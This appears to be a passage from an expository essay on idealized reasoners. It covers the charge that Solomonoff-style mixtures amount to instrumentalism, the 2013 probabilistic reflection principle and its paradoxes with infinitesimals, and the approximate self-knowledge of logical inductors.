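Critics object that this leaves only instrumentalism, the view that theories are tools for predicting observations and don't describe a reality behind them. A person can say "suppose the world is uncomputable" and think about what would follow. A program could print that sentence without believing it, but it is hard to see how a list of forecasting methods could represent the thought.

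The critics add that a program's instructions concern only its own memory. If a program rounds each calculation to 16 digits, this could mean that quantities in the world come in tiny steps, or that they vary continuously and the program approximates them. If it uses a fixed rule to produce numbers that look random, it is equally unclear whether it represents a world with real chance. Defenders of the methods reading can accept this. A program that reads the digits of Chaitin's constant from an orb and uses them to predict which theorems mathematicians will prove contains no explanation of what the digits are, and its forecasts are equally good without one.

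If the point about instructions showed that no computable reasoner has beliefs about the world, it would show the same about people with computable brains, since brain cells don't come with explanations either. But unlike the mixture, such a person can combine the sentence "the lamps are right about every program" with "p never stops" and conclude that the lamp for p will be red. She can also care whether the first sentence is true apart from anything she will observe.

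The mixture only makes forecasts. Suppose two methods on its list make the same forecasts, but one models the box as a halting device and the other models it as a very good impostor. No observation will change their relative weights, and these weights are not probabilities that either view is true. So the charge of instrumentalism against the mixture is fair. On the worlds reading, the mixture has a false belief about a real halting device, and on the methods reading it has no belief about it. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences, as logical inductors do, can avoid both outcomes.

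### Nearly accurate beliefs about oneself

A reasoner's own probabilities are also facts that she can have beliefs about. Let P(A) be the probability she gives to a sentence A, and suppose that her language has a name for P. She can then also assign a probability to a sentence such as "P(A) is between 0.2 and 0.4". Ideally, for every sentence A and all fractions a and b, she would satisfy

a < P(A) < b if and only if P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

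No coherent reasoner can do this. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, she must be certain that it is. She is then certain of G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, she is certain that P(G) is less than 1. The "if" half of the condition, which leads from her certainty to the fact, then implies that P(G) is less than 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a reasoner can satisfy the other half of the condition. Their reflection principle is

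if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, which shows that a language can't define its own truth. The loophole is that a language can still contain a name for probabilities that are nearly accurate about themselves.

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains how this avoids the contradiction. Let H be the sentence "P(H) is less than 0.3". If P(H) were 0.4, the reasoner would be certain that P(H) was between 0.35 and 0.45. She would then be certain that H was false, so P(H) would be 0, not 0.4. If P(H) were 0.2, she would similarly be certain that H was true, so P(H) would be 1, not 0.2. The only consistent value of P(H) is 0.3.

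She is then certain that P(H) is between 0.299 and 0.301, and within every narrower range around 0.3, but not that it is exactly 0.3. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is infinitesimally lower and a 70% chance that it is 0.3 or infinitesimally higher. An infinitesimal amount is greater than zero but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary number n.

Infinitesimals bring back non-standard numbers. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows this with the sentence G, which is equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1". The reflection principle makes P(G) equal to 1, because if it were any lower the reasoner would be certain of G. So she is certain that P(G) is less than 1, and also that it is greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. No ordinary number meets all these conditions. If her probabilities add up correctly over infinitely many cases, being certain of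 each condition makes her certain of all of them together, so she gives probability zero to every world in which the numbers are the ordinary ones and P has ordinary values.

She is also certain of something false, since G is false when P(G) is exactly 1. Her beliefs about her own probabilities are accurate to within any ordinary margin of error, but not exactly right.

The proof that such a reasoner is possible resembles the one for reflective oracles. It maps each coherent assignment of probabilities to the set of assignments that would describe it correctly in the sense of the reflection principle. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one assignment describes itself correctly. But the proof gives no algorithm for finding it. If the reasoner's axioms include Peano arithmetic, no coherent assignment is computable, so no program could calculate these probabilities.

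The reasoner also can't fully trust herself. The *Walkthrough* notes that a contradiction would follow if she were certain that she satisfied the reflection principle in general. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows, more strongly, that she can't assign any positive probability to the claim that she is coherent and satisfies the principle. This ruled out a plan to make such reasoners more powerful by having them repeatedly update on that claim.

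Certainty about one's own certainty causes similar trouble. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a minimal set of axioms for probabilities that apply to themselves becomes inconsistent when we add the rule that anyone who is certain of something is certain that she is certain of it. The reflection principle doesn't imply this rule. If P(A) is 1, the principle makes the reasoner certain that P(A) is above any given fraction below 1, such as 0.999, but not that it is exactly 1.

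Logical inductors have a weaker kind of self-knowledge, but a program can compute their probabilities. As a logical inductor learns, it becomes nearly certain of true statements that its current probability for a sentence lies in a given range, as long as that probability is not too close to the ends of the range. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* gives an example of what happens near the ends. Consider the claim that a brain scanner will find, at 10am tomorrow, that you give this very claim a probability below 80%. A logical inductor's probabilities for such claims get closer and closer to 80%, until it can't tell whether the scanner will find them below 80%.
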